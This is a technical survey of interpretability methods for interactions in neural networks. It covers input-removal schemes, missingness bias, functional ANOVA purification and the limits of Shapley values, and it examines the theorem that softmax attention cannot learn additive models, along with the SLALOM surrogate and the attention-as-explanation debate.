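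The order of an interaction depends on which units are treated as inputs. If "not" and "good" are separate inputs, their joint effect is a pair interaction, but if "not good" is one input, it is a single-input effect. Any model looks additive if the units are large enough. For example, when a whole review is one input, the additive explanation is just the original model.

### How many pairs and triples there are

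A table with 30 columns has 435 pairs of columns. A 224 by 224 pixel image, cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches, has 196 patches, which form 19,110 pairs and 1,235,780 triples. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Each pair or triple needs at least one new model call, so at 100 calls per second, scoring all the pairs in one text would take about 83 minutes, and scoring all the triples would take about 19 days.

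Tsang and colleagues warn in their survey of feature interactions that more tests also produce more false positives. A test that wrongly flags 1% of non-interacting pairs would flag about 5,000 in a text of this length. In tabular data, averaging over thousands of rows reduces such errors, but a particular pair of words may occur only a few times in a corpus.

Larger units reduce the number of possible interactions. If the 1,000 tokens form 40 sentences, there are only 780 pairs. But each sentence's own term then includes all interactions within that sentence, and they can no longer be separated.

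### Three ways to remove an input

Measuring an input's effect requires a prediction without it, but most networks cannot simply leave an input out. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, set out three ways to fill the gap. If $x_S$ are the inputs to keep:

- A fixed baseline replaces the others with constants $b$, such as blank tokens or black patches, giving $f(x_S, b)$.
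- A marginal average fills them in from random examples, whatever the kept inputs are, giving $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$.
- A conditional average uses only examples that agree with the kept inputs, giving $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

Suppose a corpus has ten two-word reviews: four are "great fun", four "dull mess", one "great mess" and one "dull fun". A model adds 1 point for "great" and 1 for "fun", and gives 0 to "dull", "mess" and blanks. It is additive, and it scores "great fun" at 2. The three methods give different predictions when words are missing:

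| Words kept | Fixed baseline | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "great" | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| "fun" | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pair effect | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Removing "great" lowers the model's output by 1 point with the baseline. With the marginal average, the drop is 0.5, because half of all reviews start with "great". With the conditional average, the drop is only 0.2, because four of the five reviews that end in "fun" start with "great", so "fun" already gives most of the information. The last row is the four-value test for additivity, which the conditional average fails even though the model has no interaction.

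Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional averages are the same if the inputs are independent, and that for a linear model the marginal average equals a fixed baseline set at the average input. Here that baseline would be a blank worth 0.5 points. Words in a sentence, neighbouring pixels and bonded atoms are far from independent, so the choice of method matters for them.

In text, the marginal average fills gaps with random words, which produces strings that nobody would write. The conditional average avoids such strings but can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on a function of three inputs, adding a fourth that the function did not use. When all four had pairwise correlations of 0.9, the fourth input's individual effect was as large as the others'. An auditor should therefore use the conditional average to find out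 how much an applicant's postcode reveals about the prediction, but not to find out whether the model uses the postcode.

### What networks do with blanks

Replacing a feature with a baseline takes only one model call per set of inputs, but the blank itself may affect the network's output. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A sentiment classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which cuts the odds from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, a larger change than a comma should cause.

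Their remedy is a conditional average, despite the word "marginalization" in the title. They use BERT to predict which tokens could fill the gap, run the classifier on each and weight the results by BERT's probabilities. The candidate "not" would lower the prediction to 0.457, but its probability is only 0.002. "A" has a probability of 0.009 and hardly changes the prediction. If the original comma had all the remaining probability, the average would be 0.978. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding. The drawback is that each removed word can require many model calls, even after discarding the least likely tokens, because BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens.

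Researchers disagree about whether replacing a word with a mask token is a neutral way to remove it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses a mask token, arguing that this removes the word's meaning without creating unnatural inputs. Kim and colleagues rejected this option because BERT is trained with mask tokens only in pre-training, not when it learns to classify. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between types of language model. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask token does represent missing information, whereas models that generate text one token at a time have no token trained this way. The argument from training seems stronger, since we can't expect a network to treat a symbol as neutral unless it has learned to.

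Deleting a token shifts the positions of later tokens and may change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) therefore leaves the token in place and blocks the other tokens from attending to it.

For images, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared blacking out patches with leaving them out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, needs a complete grid of pixels. As they blacked out more patches, it increasingly predicted classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares. Once they had blacked out a quarter of the image, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. A vision transformer treats each patch as a token with its own position code, so they could drop the tokens instead, and its predictions were much more stable.

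The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet using each of eight colours to fill the removed patches. The resulting lists of most important patches agreed with each other little more than random lists would. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches removed reduced the problem, but this requires access to the model and retraining.

A transformer has the same trouble if its patches are blacked out instead of dropped. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant patches, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Instead of retraining the network, they multiply its class scores by a matrix and add a constant for each class. With two classes, this correction has six parameters.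 They fit it so that the prediction on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the full one, and report that it often does as well as retraining or better. The corrected output in effect estimates what the network would predict from the full input, so it is roughly a conditional average.

In a molecular graph, deleting an atom also deletes its bonds and may split the molecule in two. Blanking the atom's attributes instead leaves a node that doesn't correspond to any element.

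The functional ANOVA decomposition needs predictions from heavily masked inputs. To find the effect of one word in a text of 1,000, it compares the prediction from that word alone with the prediction from no words. Kim and colleagues replace at most 20% of the tokens in their evaluation, because BERT's guesses get worse as more of the text is missing, and Sridhar and colleagues find that the bias depends strongly on the share of inputs removed. So the single-input effects, which should be the easiest to interpret, depend on the least reliable predictions.

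### Synergy and redundancy

The pair effect of −0.6 for "great fun" corrects for double counting and is not an interaction inside the model. Each word on its own raises the expected score by 0.8, partly because it makes the other word more likely, but together they raise it by only 1. This is redundancy, where two inputs carry overlapping information. Synergy is the opposite case, where two inputs together provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone, as with "not" and "bad".

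In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu distinguish synergy from redundancy by the covariance between a term of the conditional decomposition and the model's output. For a term that is not zero everywhere, a positive covariance indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. The pair term for "great fun" has a covariance of −0.48, which indicates redundancy. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) instead adds inputs in random orders and scores each pair from −1 to +1. Pairs score near −1 if they are synergistic, with each input contributing mainly when added after the other, and +1 if they are perfectly redundant.

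The sign of the covariance can mislead when two features are correlated and also interact. *InstaSHAP* analyzes the function $x + xy$ for two normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, where the covariance of the pair term is $1 - 4\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.6 this is −0.44, so the pair counts as redundant even though the function contains the product $xy$. Adding $y$ to a model that already has $x$ still explains a further $1 - \rho^2$ of variance, or 0.64.

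The California housing data may be a real case. Fumagalli and colleagues find a negative pair effect for latitude and longitude and interpret it as redundancy, but Tsang and colleagues found that the two also have a strong joint effect on prices.

### Purification

The same function can be written in many additive forms, and *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of form can change the interpretation. When the inputs are fair coin flips, the logical functions AND and OR have the same single-input effects, and their pair effects are equal in size and opposite in sign, even though the two functions seem to describe different interactions. Each is a mixture of single-input effects and XOR, which depends only on whether the two inputs differ.

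Purification removes the ambiguity by moving everything it can out of the larger terms without changing the predictions. For a heatmap, it subtracts the average of each row and adds it to the curve for that row's input, then does the same with the columns. It repeats this until every row and column average is zero, then moves the average of each curve into the constant.

In the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$ with fair coin flips, the pair table has a 3 where both inputs are 1 and zeros elsewhere. The row for $x_1 = 1$ averages 1.5, so this amount moves to the curve for $x_1$, and the row becomes −1.5 and 1.5. The columns now average −0.75 and 0.75, and these amounts move to the curve for $x_2$. The table is left with 0.75 where the inputs match and −0.75 where they differ. The slopes of the two curves are now 2.5 and 3.5, the same as in the functional ANOVA decomposition.

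Lengerich and colleagues found that purification greatly changed the effects read from real models. On the California data, the unpurified heatmap of latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a reoffending risk score that courts use in bail decisions. Many single-input effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in purified trees and in other additive models.

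The averages should be weighted to reflect how common each combination of inputs is. If all the weights are equal, the procedure needs one pass through the rows and columns, and otherwise it needs only a few more. The weights are hard to estimate for text, because a table of word pairs for a 30,000-word vocabulary would have 900 million cells, most of them empty.

This procedure and the conditional average give different decompositions when inputs are correlated. For "great fun", purification leaves the pair term at zero because the model has none, while the conditional decomposition gives −0.6. Redundancy therefore appears as a pair effect only in the conditional decomposition.

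### What Shapley values can and cannot establish

*InstaSHAP* uses the conditional decomposition to determine when Shapley values are enough to answer questions about a model. It defines a hypothesis test as a yes-or-no question to be settled from the explanation alone. The paper's theorem states that Shapley explanations pass every such test on a class of functions if and only if those functions have no interactions. A version that also scores sets of up to $k$ inputs passes every test only if the functions have no interactions of order higher than $k$.

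Blair Bilodeau and colleagues had already described tests that Shapley values fail, such as detecting whether an input matters near a given point. *InstaSHAP* argues that one value cannot describe a whole neighbourhood. In the function $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero at $x_1 = 0.25$, although the function depends on $x_1$ there. Computing the value at many settings of $x_1$ traces the whole curve, which shows this dependence.

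Interactions remain a problem even with these traced curves. In the running example, starting at (1, 1) and switching off one input at a time changes the Shapley value of $x_1$ from 1.625 to −1.625 and that of $x_2$ from 2.125 to −2.125. An additive function with slopes of 3.25 and 4.25 and the same average would produce exactly these curves, but it would predict −1.5 at (0, 0), where the true value is 0. We therefore cannot tell from the curves whether the model ever predicts a negative number. Recomputing all the Shapley values at every point would settle this, since they add up to the prediction minus the average, but querying the model would be easier.

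A defender of Shapley values can answer that they are summaries, as Fumagalli and colleagues describe them, and were never meant as hypothesis tests. An average also loses information, but that does not make it wrong. In Fumagalli and colleagues' example, a model scores the film review "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the score on its own, yet its Shapley value is positive because it interacts positively with "bad" and "enjoyable". The positive value correctly describes the word's overall contribution to this sentence, but a reader would be mistaken to conclude that "but" is a positive word. The defence is convincing, but it does not help users who draw such conclusions.

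### Checking with an additive model

*InstaSHAP* proposes checking Shapley explanations by training an additive model on the same data and comparing its accuracy with that of the black box. If the accuracies match, people can generally trust the explanations for that data. If the additive model is much less accurate, either it needs better training or the Shapley values leave out something important.

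On bike rentals, single-input curves left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, a multilayer perceptron left 6.59%, and an additive model with 20 selected sets of up to three inputs left 6.23%. In predicting which tree species covers a plot of land, single-input curves reached 72.4% accuracy, the perceptron 80.4%, and an additive model with 50 sets of up to five inputs 82.2%. The paper presents the tree data as a case of redundancy because altitude and soil type are correlated. But redundancy alone cannot explain the eight-point gap between the single-input curves and the perceptron, because a sum of curves can represent overlapping information.

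For the same reason, the check can reveal missing synergy, but passing it does not rule out redundancy. An additive model in which "great" always adds 1 point fits the "great fun" corpus exactly, yet the conditional Shapley value of "great" is 0.5 next to "fun" and 0.8 next to "mess". This limitation follows from another theorem in the paper, which shows that with correlated inputs, additive models can represent more functions than decompositions without pair effects can.

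The paper also introduces a way to train additive models that purifies them along the way. The training objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big(f(x;S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} \phi_T(x_T)\Big)^2$$

where $f(x;S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are visible, minus the overall average. The sets $S$ are random, with the weights that define the Shapley value, so most leave either very few or nearly all of the inputs visible. A term $\phi_T$ counts only if all its inputs are visible. When only "great" is visible, its own term must therefore account for the full rise of 0.8. When both words are visible, the pair term has to supply the −0.6. Splitting each term equally among its inputs then gives the Shapley values without any further model calls.

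In practice, $f(x;S)$ comes from a surrogate model trained to predict from masked inputs, a technique that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also uses to approximate conditional averages. On intensive-care records, five additive models trained on masked inputs averaged 91.3% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training, and their curves varied less from one model to the next.

### The bird experiment

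Enouen and Liu applied the check to photographs of 200 bird species from 37 families. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions that add up scores from small blocks of neighbouring patches. In the most restricted version, each score depends on a single patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so no patches can interact.

| Model | Largest interaction, in patches | Species accuracy | Family accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
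| Single patches | 1 | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Blocks of 2 by 2 | 4 | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Blocks of 3 by 3 | 9 | 46.8% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Unrestricted | 65.0% | 81.8% |

Random guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so single patches carry a lot of information, but accuracy with them is still 31.8 points below the full network's. Blocks of four patches recover 12.6 of these points, and blocks of nine recover only one more. *InstaSHAP* concludes that the full network depends on interactions over longer distances or of higher order, and that Shapley values oversimplify what it does. Distance is a plausible explanation because a block of neighbouring patches rarely shows both a bird's beak and its tail.

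However, according to the paper, a better additive architecture might narrow the gap, and other designs for additive models over patches exist. All the networks also started mostly from pretrained weights, which probably suited the ordinary ResNet better than the restricted versions. These particular additive models lose a great deal of accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from missing interactions.

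## Why softmax attention does not behave additively

A better design might narrow the accuracy gap in the bird experiment, but some limits don't depend on tuning. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without position information cannot represent an additive model of its tokens, except for trivial ones. The proof is short and correct, but it covers less than the title suggests.

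### The repeated-word proof

An additive text classifier starts from a constant and adds a weight for each token. Leemann and colleagues let the weight depend on the token's position $i$ as well:

$$F([t_1, \dots, t_n]) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

Here $F$ is the log-odds that a review is positive. If $b$ is zero and "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 at every position, then one "perfect" scores 1.5, two score 3 and three score 4.5.

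Now suppose a one-layer transformer reads a text that consists of $k$ copies of "perfect".

1. Without position information, every copy starts as the same vector, so all the attention scores are equal.
2. The softmax turns $k$ equal scores into $k$ weights of $1/k$, because the weights must sum to 1.
3. The attention step computes a weighted sum of $k$ identical value vectors $v$. The result is $v$, whether there is one copy or a hundred.
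4. The rest of the network sees only this result and the token's own starting vector, which arrives through the residual connection. Neither depends on $k$, so the prediction doesn't either.

The additive model's prediction, however, must change when a $j$-th copy of a word is added, unless $w_j$ is zero for that word. The only additive models that avoid the contradiction are constants and those that depend on the first token alone. Extra attention heads don't help, because each head returns its own fixed vector however many copies there are.

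The argument extends to any number of layers. After the first layer, every position again holds the same vector, and that vector does not depend on the text's length. The proof started from these conditions, so it applies to each later layer in turn. It also holds for a decoder such as GPT-2, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The fifth copy, for example, gives a weight of 1/5 to each of the first five copies, and the average is still $v$.

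A perceptron avoids the problem because its units add their inputs without dividing by anything. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) reports the same constraint in models trained to count cells of one colour in a grid. The standard transformer failed, which the paper attributes to attention weights having to sum to 1. A variant without this constraint counted correctly in every test.

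### Texts of one length

The contradiction arises only between texts of different lengths. Suppose instead that every text has exactly $n$ tokens and that all attention weights are equal. The attention output is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v(t_j)$$

which is a sum of functions that each see one token. The residual connection adds another function of a single token. If the later steps are linear, the prediction is an additive model.

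Real transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on every token that contributed to the vector, so this step brings interactions back. A non-linear perceptron after the attention step can do the same.

Unequal attention weights also create interactions. In this example, each two-word text is drawn from "great", which has a value of 2, "dull", which has −1, and a filler word, which has 0. The table shows the attention output when all three words attract equal attention, and when "great" attracts $e \approx 2.72$ times as much as either of the others.

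| Text | Equal attention | More attention to "great" |
|---|---|---|
| great, dull | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| great, filler | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| filler, dull | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| filler, filler | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four-value test | 0.00 | 0.23 |

With equal attention, the test gives zero, so the words do not interact. In the last column, the words interact because "great" reduces the attention weight on whichever word is next to it.

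Softmax attention therefore departs from additivity in two ways. It averages over tokens instead of adding them, which matters when the length of the text changes, and raising one token's weight lowers the others', even at a fixed length. The theorem relies only on the averaging. Whether averaging affects an explanation depends on how the explainer removes words. Deleting a word shortens the text, but replacing it with a mask token keeps the length fixed, so only the dependence between weights and the later non-linear steps can make an additive surrogate inaccurate. Methods such as SPEX search trained language models for the resulting interactions.

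The theorem is also compatible with universal approximation results, because those concern inputs of a fixed size. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025), for example, proves that a single layer with one softmax attention head can approximate any continuous function, including additive functions, as closely as desired on a bounded domain.

### Position codes

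The proof omits positional information, which nearly all transformers in use have. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about counting in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. Repeating a whole text leaves every average the same, so a transformer without position codes can compute what proportion of the text a word makes up, but not how many times it appears. They add that even a simple code marking the last position removes this restriction. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives its own version of the repeated-token argument, with the same caveat.

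Leemann and colleagues accept that position codes could in theory distinguish texts of different lengths, but argue that this matters little in practice. To recover a sum, the perceptron after the attention step would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and a context of 1,024, there are $30{,}000^{1024}$ texts. BERT's perceptrons have 3,072 hidden units and can represent only a tiny fraction of that many input–output pairs. They conclude that the inversion is impossible for networks of realistic size.

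This argument seems too pessimistic, because the network doesn't have to treat each text separately. If attention is uniform, one coordinate of its output can hold the average weight $a$ of the words, and the sum is just $n \times a$. For "perfect bad the", with weights of 1.5, −1 and 0, the average is 1/6, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.5. In a decoder, the last token's position is the length of the text. Let the position code contain a coordinate $p_\ell$ that is 1 for length $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be a large constant. Two hidden units for each possible length then do the multiplication exactly:

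$$\sum_{\ell} \Big[\text{ReLU}\big(\ell a - M(1-p_\ell)\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-\ell a - M(1-p_\ell)\big)\Big] = n a$$

This takes 60 hidden units for texts of up to 30 words. Yehudai and colleagues note that layer normalisation can be set up to leave its input unchanged, so it needn't interfere. A transformer with position codes *can* therefore represent an additive model up to a maximum length, but whether training finds such a solution is still an open question.

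The perceptron does have to grow with the length of the text. Yehudai and colleagues study a way of counting in which a token attends only to its own copies, so that each copy gets a weight of one over the count. The perceptron must then compute $1/x$ to recover the count, and they prove that a ReLU network needs a width proportional to the length of the text to compute this precisely enough. A long document therefore needs a wide network, but the width grows far more slowly than exponentially.

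### The start token and very long texts

BERT adds a classification token at the start of every text and makes its prediction from that token. Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token in their analysis. But a start token followed by copies of "perfect" is not a text of identical tokens, so the proof no longer applies as it stands. Suppose all attention scores are equal, the start token has a value of 0 and "perfect" has a value of 1. The output for $k$ copies is then $k/(k+1)$, or 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for one, two and three copies, and a later layer can compute $k$ from it. *Contextual Counting* (2024) found trained models without position codes whose output depends on the number of repeated tokens in this way. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a start token is enough for a decoder without position codes to recover every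 token's absolute position.

The theorem's conclusion partly holds again for long texts. The difference between 99/100 and 100/101 is about 0.0001, whereas an additive model must respond as strongly to the hundredth "perfect" as to the first. Barbero, Banino and colleagues prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) that when the last token of a sequence is repeated once more, the final representations of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Their result allows for position information, provided that it fades with distance and affects only the attention scores. The low-precision numbers that language models use can then erase the difference. When Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a run of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

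At moderate lengths, the information survives. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked five small language models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten words. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. Yet from the first layer on, a linear function of its internal state predicted the true count with an $R^2$ above 0.99, for lists of 3 to 15 words. One perceptron block near the end of the network overwrote the count with the wrong answer. Only the length of the list varied between prompts, so the linear function may depend on the position of the last token rather than on a count. Either way, attention did not make these lists indistinguishable, whereas it does in the proof.

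### The ten-word test

Leemann and colleagues support the theorem with an experiment on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2, all with their usual positional encodings. They made up a language of ten words and gave each a fixed weight: 1.5 for "perfect", 1 for "best", 0.6 for "good", −1.5 for "worst", −1 for "bad", −0.6 for "ok", and 0 for "the", "we", "movie" and "watch". They drew texts with an average of 15 words and a maximum of 30, then randomly labelled each one positive or negative. The log-odds of a positive label were the sum of the text's word weights, so the true relation was exactly additive.

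After training, the models received texts that repeated "perfect" more and more often. A two-layer ReLU network followed the linear rise in the correct output with some error, but the transformers' output stayed almost constant, and adding layers didn't help. This also distorted the Shapley values. Each "perfect" should score 1.5 at any length, but for BERT and GPT-2 the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

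These test texts are very unlike the training texts. In the training distribution, only one word in 20 was "perfect", and a text of one or two words would turn up about once in 2.3 million draws, but the models were trained on at most 25,000 texts. At the other extreme, ten copies of "perfect" have log-odds of 15, more than six standard deviations from the average. The ReLU network generalised to such cases and the transformers did not, which is informative, but only about what the models learned. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found that transformers fail at tasks for several reasons, including limits on what they can represent, failures of learning and the effects of position codes. It also found that small transformers trained from scratch and pretrained language models fail at different tasks.

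A smaller example in the paper shows how much depends on comparing lengths. A four-layer BERT gave these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

An additive model that matches the first two rows must give "perfect" a weight of zero in the second position. It would therefore score "worst perfect" the same as "worst", at −2.6, but BERT's score was 0.0. An additive model can fit the three two-word texts on their own, with a weight of 1.25 for each "perfect" and −1.25 for each "worst".

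Leemann and colleagues also fitted three surrogates to the transformers' outputs on 10,000 new texts from the same artificial language. The first was linear, with one weight per word. The second had a separate weight for each word at each position, and the third was their own model, SLALOM. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Network | Layers | Linear | Weights by position | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
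| BERT | 1 | 0.263 | 0.433 | 0.073 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.446 | 0.514 | 0.188 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.283 | 0.444 | 0.108 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.508 | 0.716 | 0.275 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.488 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.257 | 0.544 | 0.203 |

SLALOM has the lowest error every time, but the transformers still appear close to additive on ordinary texts. The true log-odds in this language have a variance of about 5.6, and if the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear surrogate leaves only 4% to 9% of the variance unexplained. The position-specific model includes the linear one as a special case, so its larger errors must come from how it was fitted, with 300 weights and a penalty that shrinks them.

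### SLALOM

SLALOM stands for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token $t$ two numbers, a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$, and predicts

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

A token's value is the score it would get by itself, and its importance determines how much weight it takes from other tokens. Despite its name, SLALOM is not an additive model, because each $\alpha_i$ depends on all the tokens.

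Suppose "great" from the earlier table has $v = 2$ and $s = 1$, and "dull" has $v = -1$ and $s = 0$. Their weights are $e/(e+1) = 0.73$ and 0.27, so SLALOM scores the two words together at $0.73 \times 2 - 0.27 = 1.19$, while the plain sum of their values is 1. Adding a second "great" raises the plain sum to 3 but SLALOM's score only to 1.53, and that score stays below 2 however many copies of "great" we add.

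A transformer can represent SLALOM with one attention head. In Leemann and colleagues' construction, each token's starting vector stores $s$ and $v$, and the head uses $s$ as the attention score and passes $v$ on as the value. SLALOM is in effect a head that ignores context, since the importance of "great" is the same whichever token attends to it.

Anyone who can query a model that is exactly a SLALOM can recover its numbers with $2|V| - 1$ queries, where $|V|$ is the number of different tokens. Querying each token alone gives all the values. Pairing each remaining token with a reference token then gives the importances. In the example, the pair's score of 1.19 lies 73% of the way from −1 to 2, so "great" has a weight of 0.73, and $\ln(0.73/0.27) = 1$ is the difference in importance. Only differences can be recovered, because adding the same amount to every importance changes nothing, so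 Leemann and colleagues fix the total. For a review with 200 different tokens this takes 399 queries. (If a token has the same value as the reference, the pair reveals nothing and a second reference has to stand in.)

The exact procedure is numerically unstable, so two fitting methods replace it. SLALOM-eff fits the parameters to the model's outputs on random two-token texts, which are quick to process. SLALOM-fidel uses copies of the original text with up to five tokens deleted.

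SLALOM still can't handle negation. Its score is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest value in the text. "Not" would therefore need a negative value in "not good" and a positive one in "not bad", as it would in a plain sum. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

### SLALOM on real reviews

The main test on real data used film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict how the classifier's output would change. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Because the test measures fidelity, this result supports the claim that SLALOM's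 form suits transformers better than a plain sum.

Two things may inflate the margin. SLALOM-fidel learned from small deletions much like those in the test, and fitting a linear model to the same deletions would show how much this helped. The LRP variant used in the comparison also has a known weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found that, on a sentiment dataset, its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the effect of removing one token at a time. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the method bypassed the softmax.

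The results differ when explainers are judged by how they rank tokens. The insertion test adds tokens in order from the explainer's highest-ranked to its lowest, and the deletion test removes them in the same order. The results are averages over the three networks, and SLALOM's two numbers for each token are combined into one score.

| Test | SLALOM-fidel | SLALOM-eff | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
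| IMDB, insertion (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.094 |
| IMDB, deletion (higher is better) | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.731 |
| Yelp, insertion (lower is better) | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Yelp, deletion (higher is better) | 0.687 | 0.801 | 0.854 | 0.663 |

SLALOM at best ties with Shapley values, with both scoring 0.032 on an IMDB test that the paper's text describes as insertion but a caption labels "deletion". It is clearly worse on Yelp deletion. Since these tests use only the order of the tokens, an additive explanation can do well even if it predicts the size of each change badly. SLALOM also beat Shapley values and LIME in ranking words for a classifier with no attention, so a good ranking is not evidence that a network behaves like SLALOM.

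The combined score also has a flaw. Leemann and colleagues derive it from how the prediction changes when a token's importance decreases slightly, which gives $\alpha_i(v(t_i) - F)$. But they rank tokens by $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$, which omits the subtraction of $F$. Because the prediction is an average, a word with a value of 0.5 lowers the score of a review that scores 1.19, yet the word's combined score is positive.

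Speed is a clearer advantage. With 5,000 samples, SLALOM-eff took 2.0 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for Shapley values. Having both an importance and a value for each token also helps find faults. In a BERT classifier, Leemann and colleagues looked for tokens with high importance and strongly negative values, and found harmless words such as "somehow", "probably" and "however". With four small edits, including adding some of these words, they turned a positive classification negative without really changing what the review said.

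### The dispute over attention weights

Long before SLALOM, many researchers read attention weights as importance scores. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. They looked for such alternatives by shuffling the weights and by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden. The model attended to "garden" in Sandra's sentence, but other weights would have produced a similar output.

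Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. Alternative weights picked by hand for one example are not weights a trained model would produce. They proposed four tests, one of which replaces the learned weights with equal ones. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises the results. On some datasets equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could hardly explain those predictions. But a plain perceptron given the weights another model had learned did much better than one without them, so the weights did carry information about the words.

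The formula for attention helps to explain both findings. A token contributes its weight times its value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine the contribution. In the text that repeats "perfect", all the value vectors are identical, so *any* weights that sum to 1 give the same output. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero contributes nothing of its own, although it leaves less weight for the others. Jain and Wallace and their critics mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and mix each word with its neighbours before attention is applied, so equal weights don't make those models additive in the words. In a transformer, the inputs to attention are also already mixed from the second layer on.

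Several later methods add information that attention weights leave out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares raw attention with measures that also use the size or direction of the value vectors. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) uses functions of the attention weights as capacities in a flow network and derives each token's score from the maximum flow. The original dispute remains unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls it contested, noting that most of the evidence comes from encoder classifiers rather than models that generate text. The non-additivity theorem does not settle the dispute either, because a weight can be informative without being a term in a sum.

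### Work since the theorem

Researchers still fit additive surrogates to transformers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that removes parts of a language model's input at random, converts the probability of the model's original answer to log-odds, and fits a linear model with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The method works because a language model's answer often depends on only a few parts of its input. It also fits a new surrogate for every input. The theorem rules out one set of weights that holds for all texts of all lengths, but each surrogate only has to be roughly right for variations on one text.

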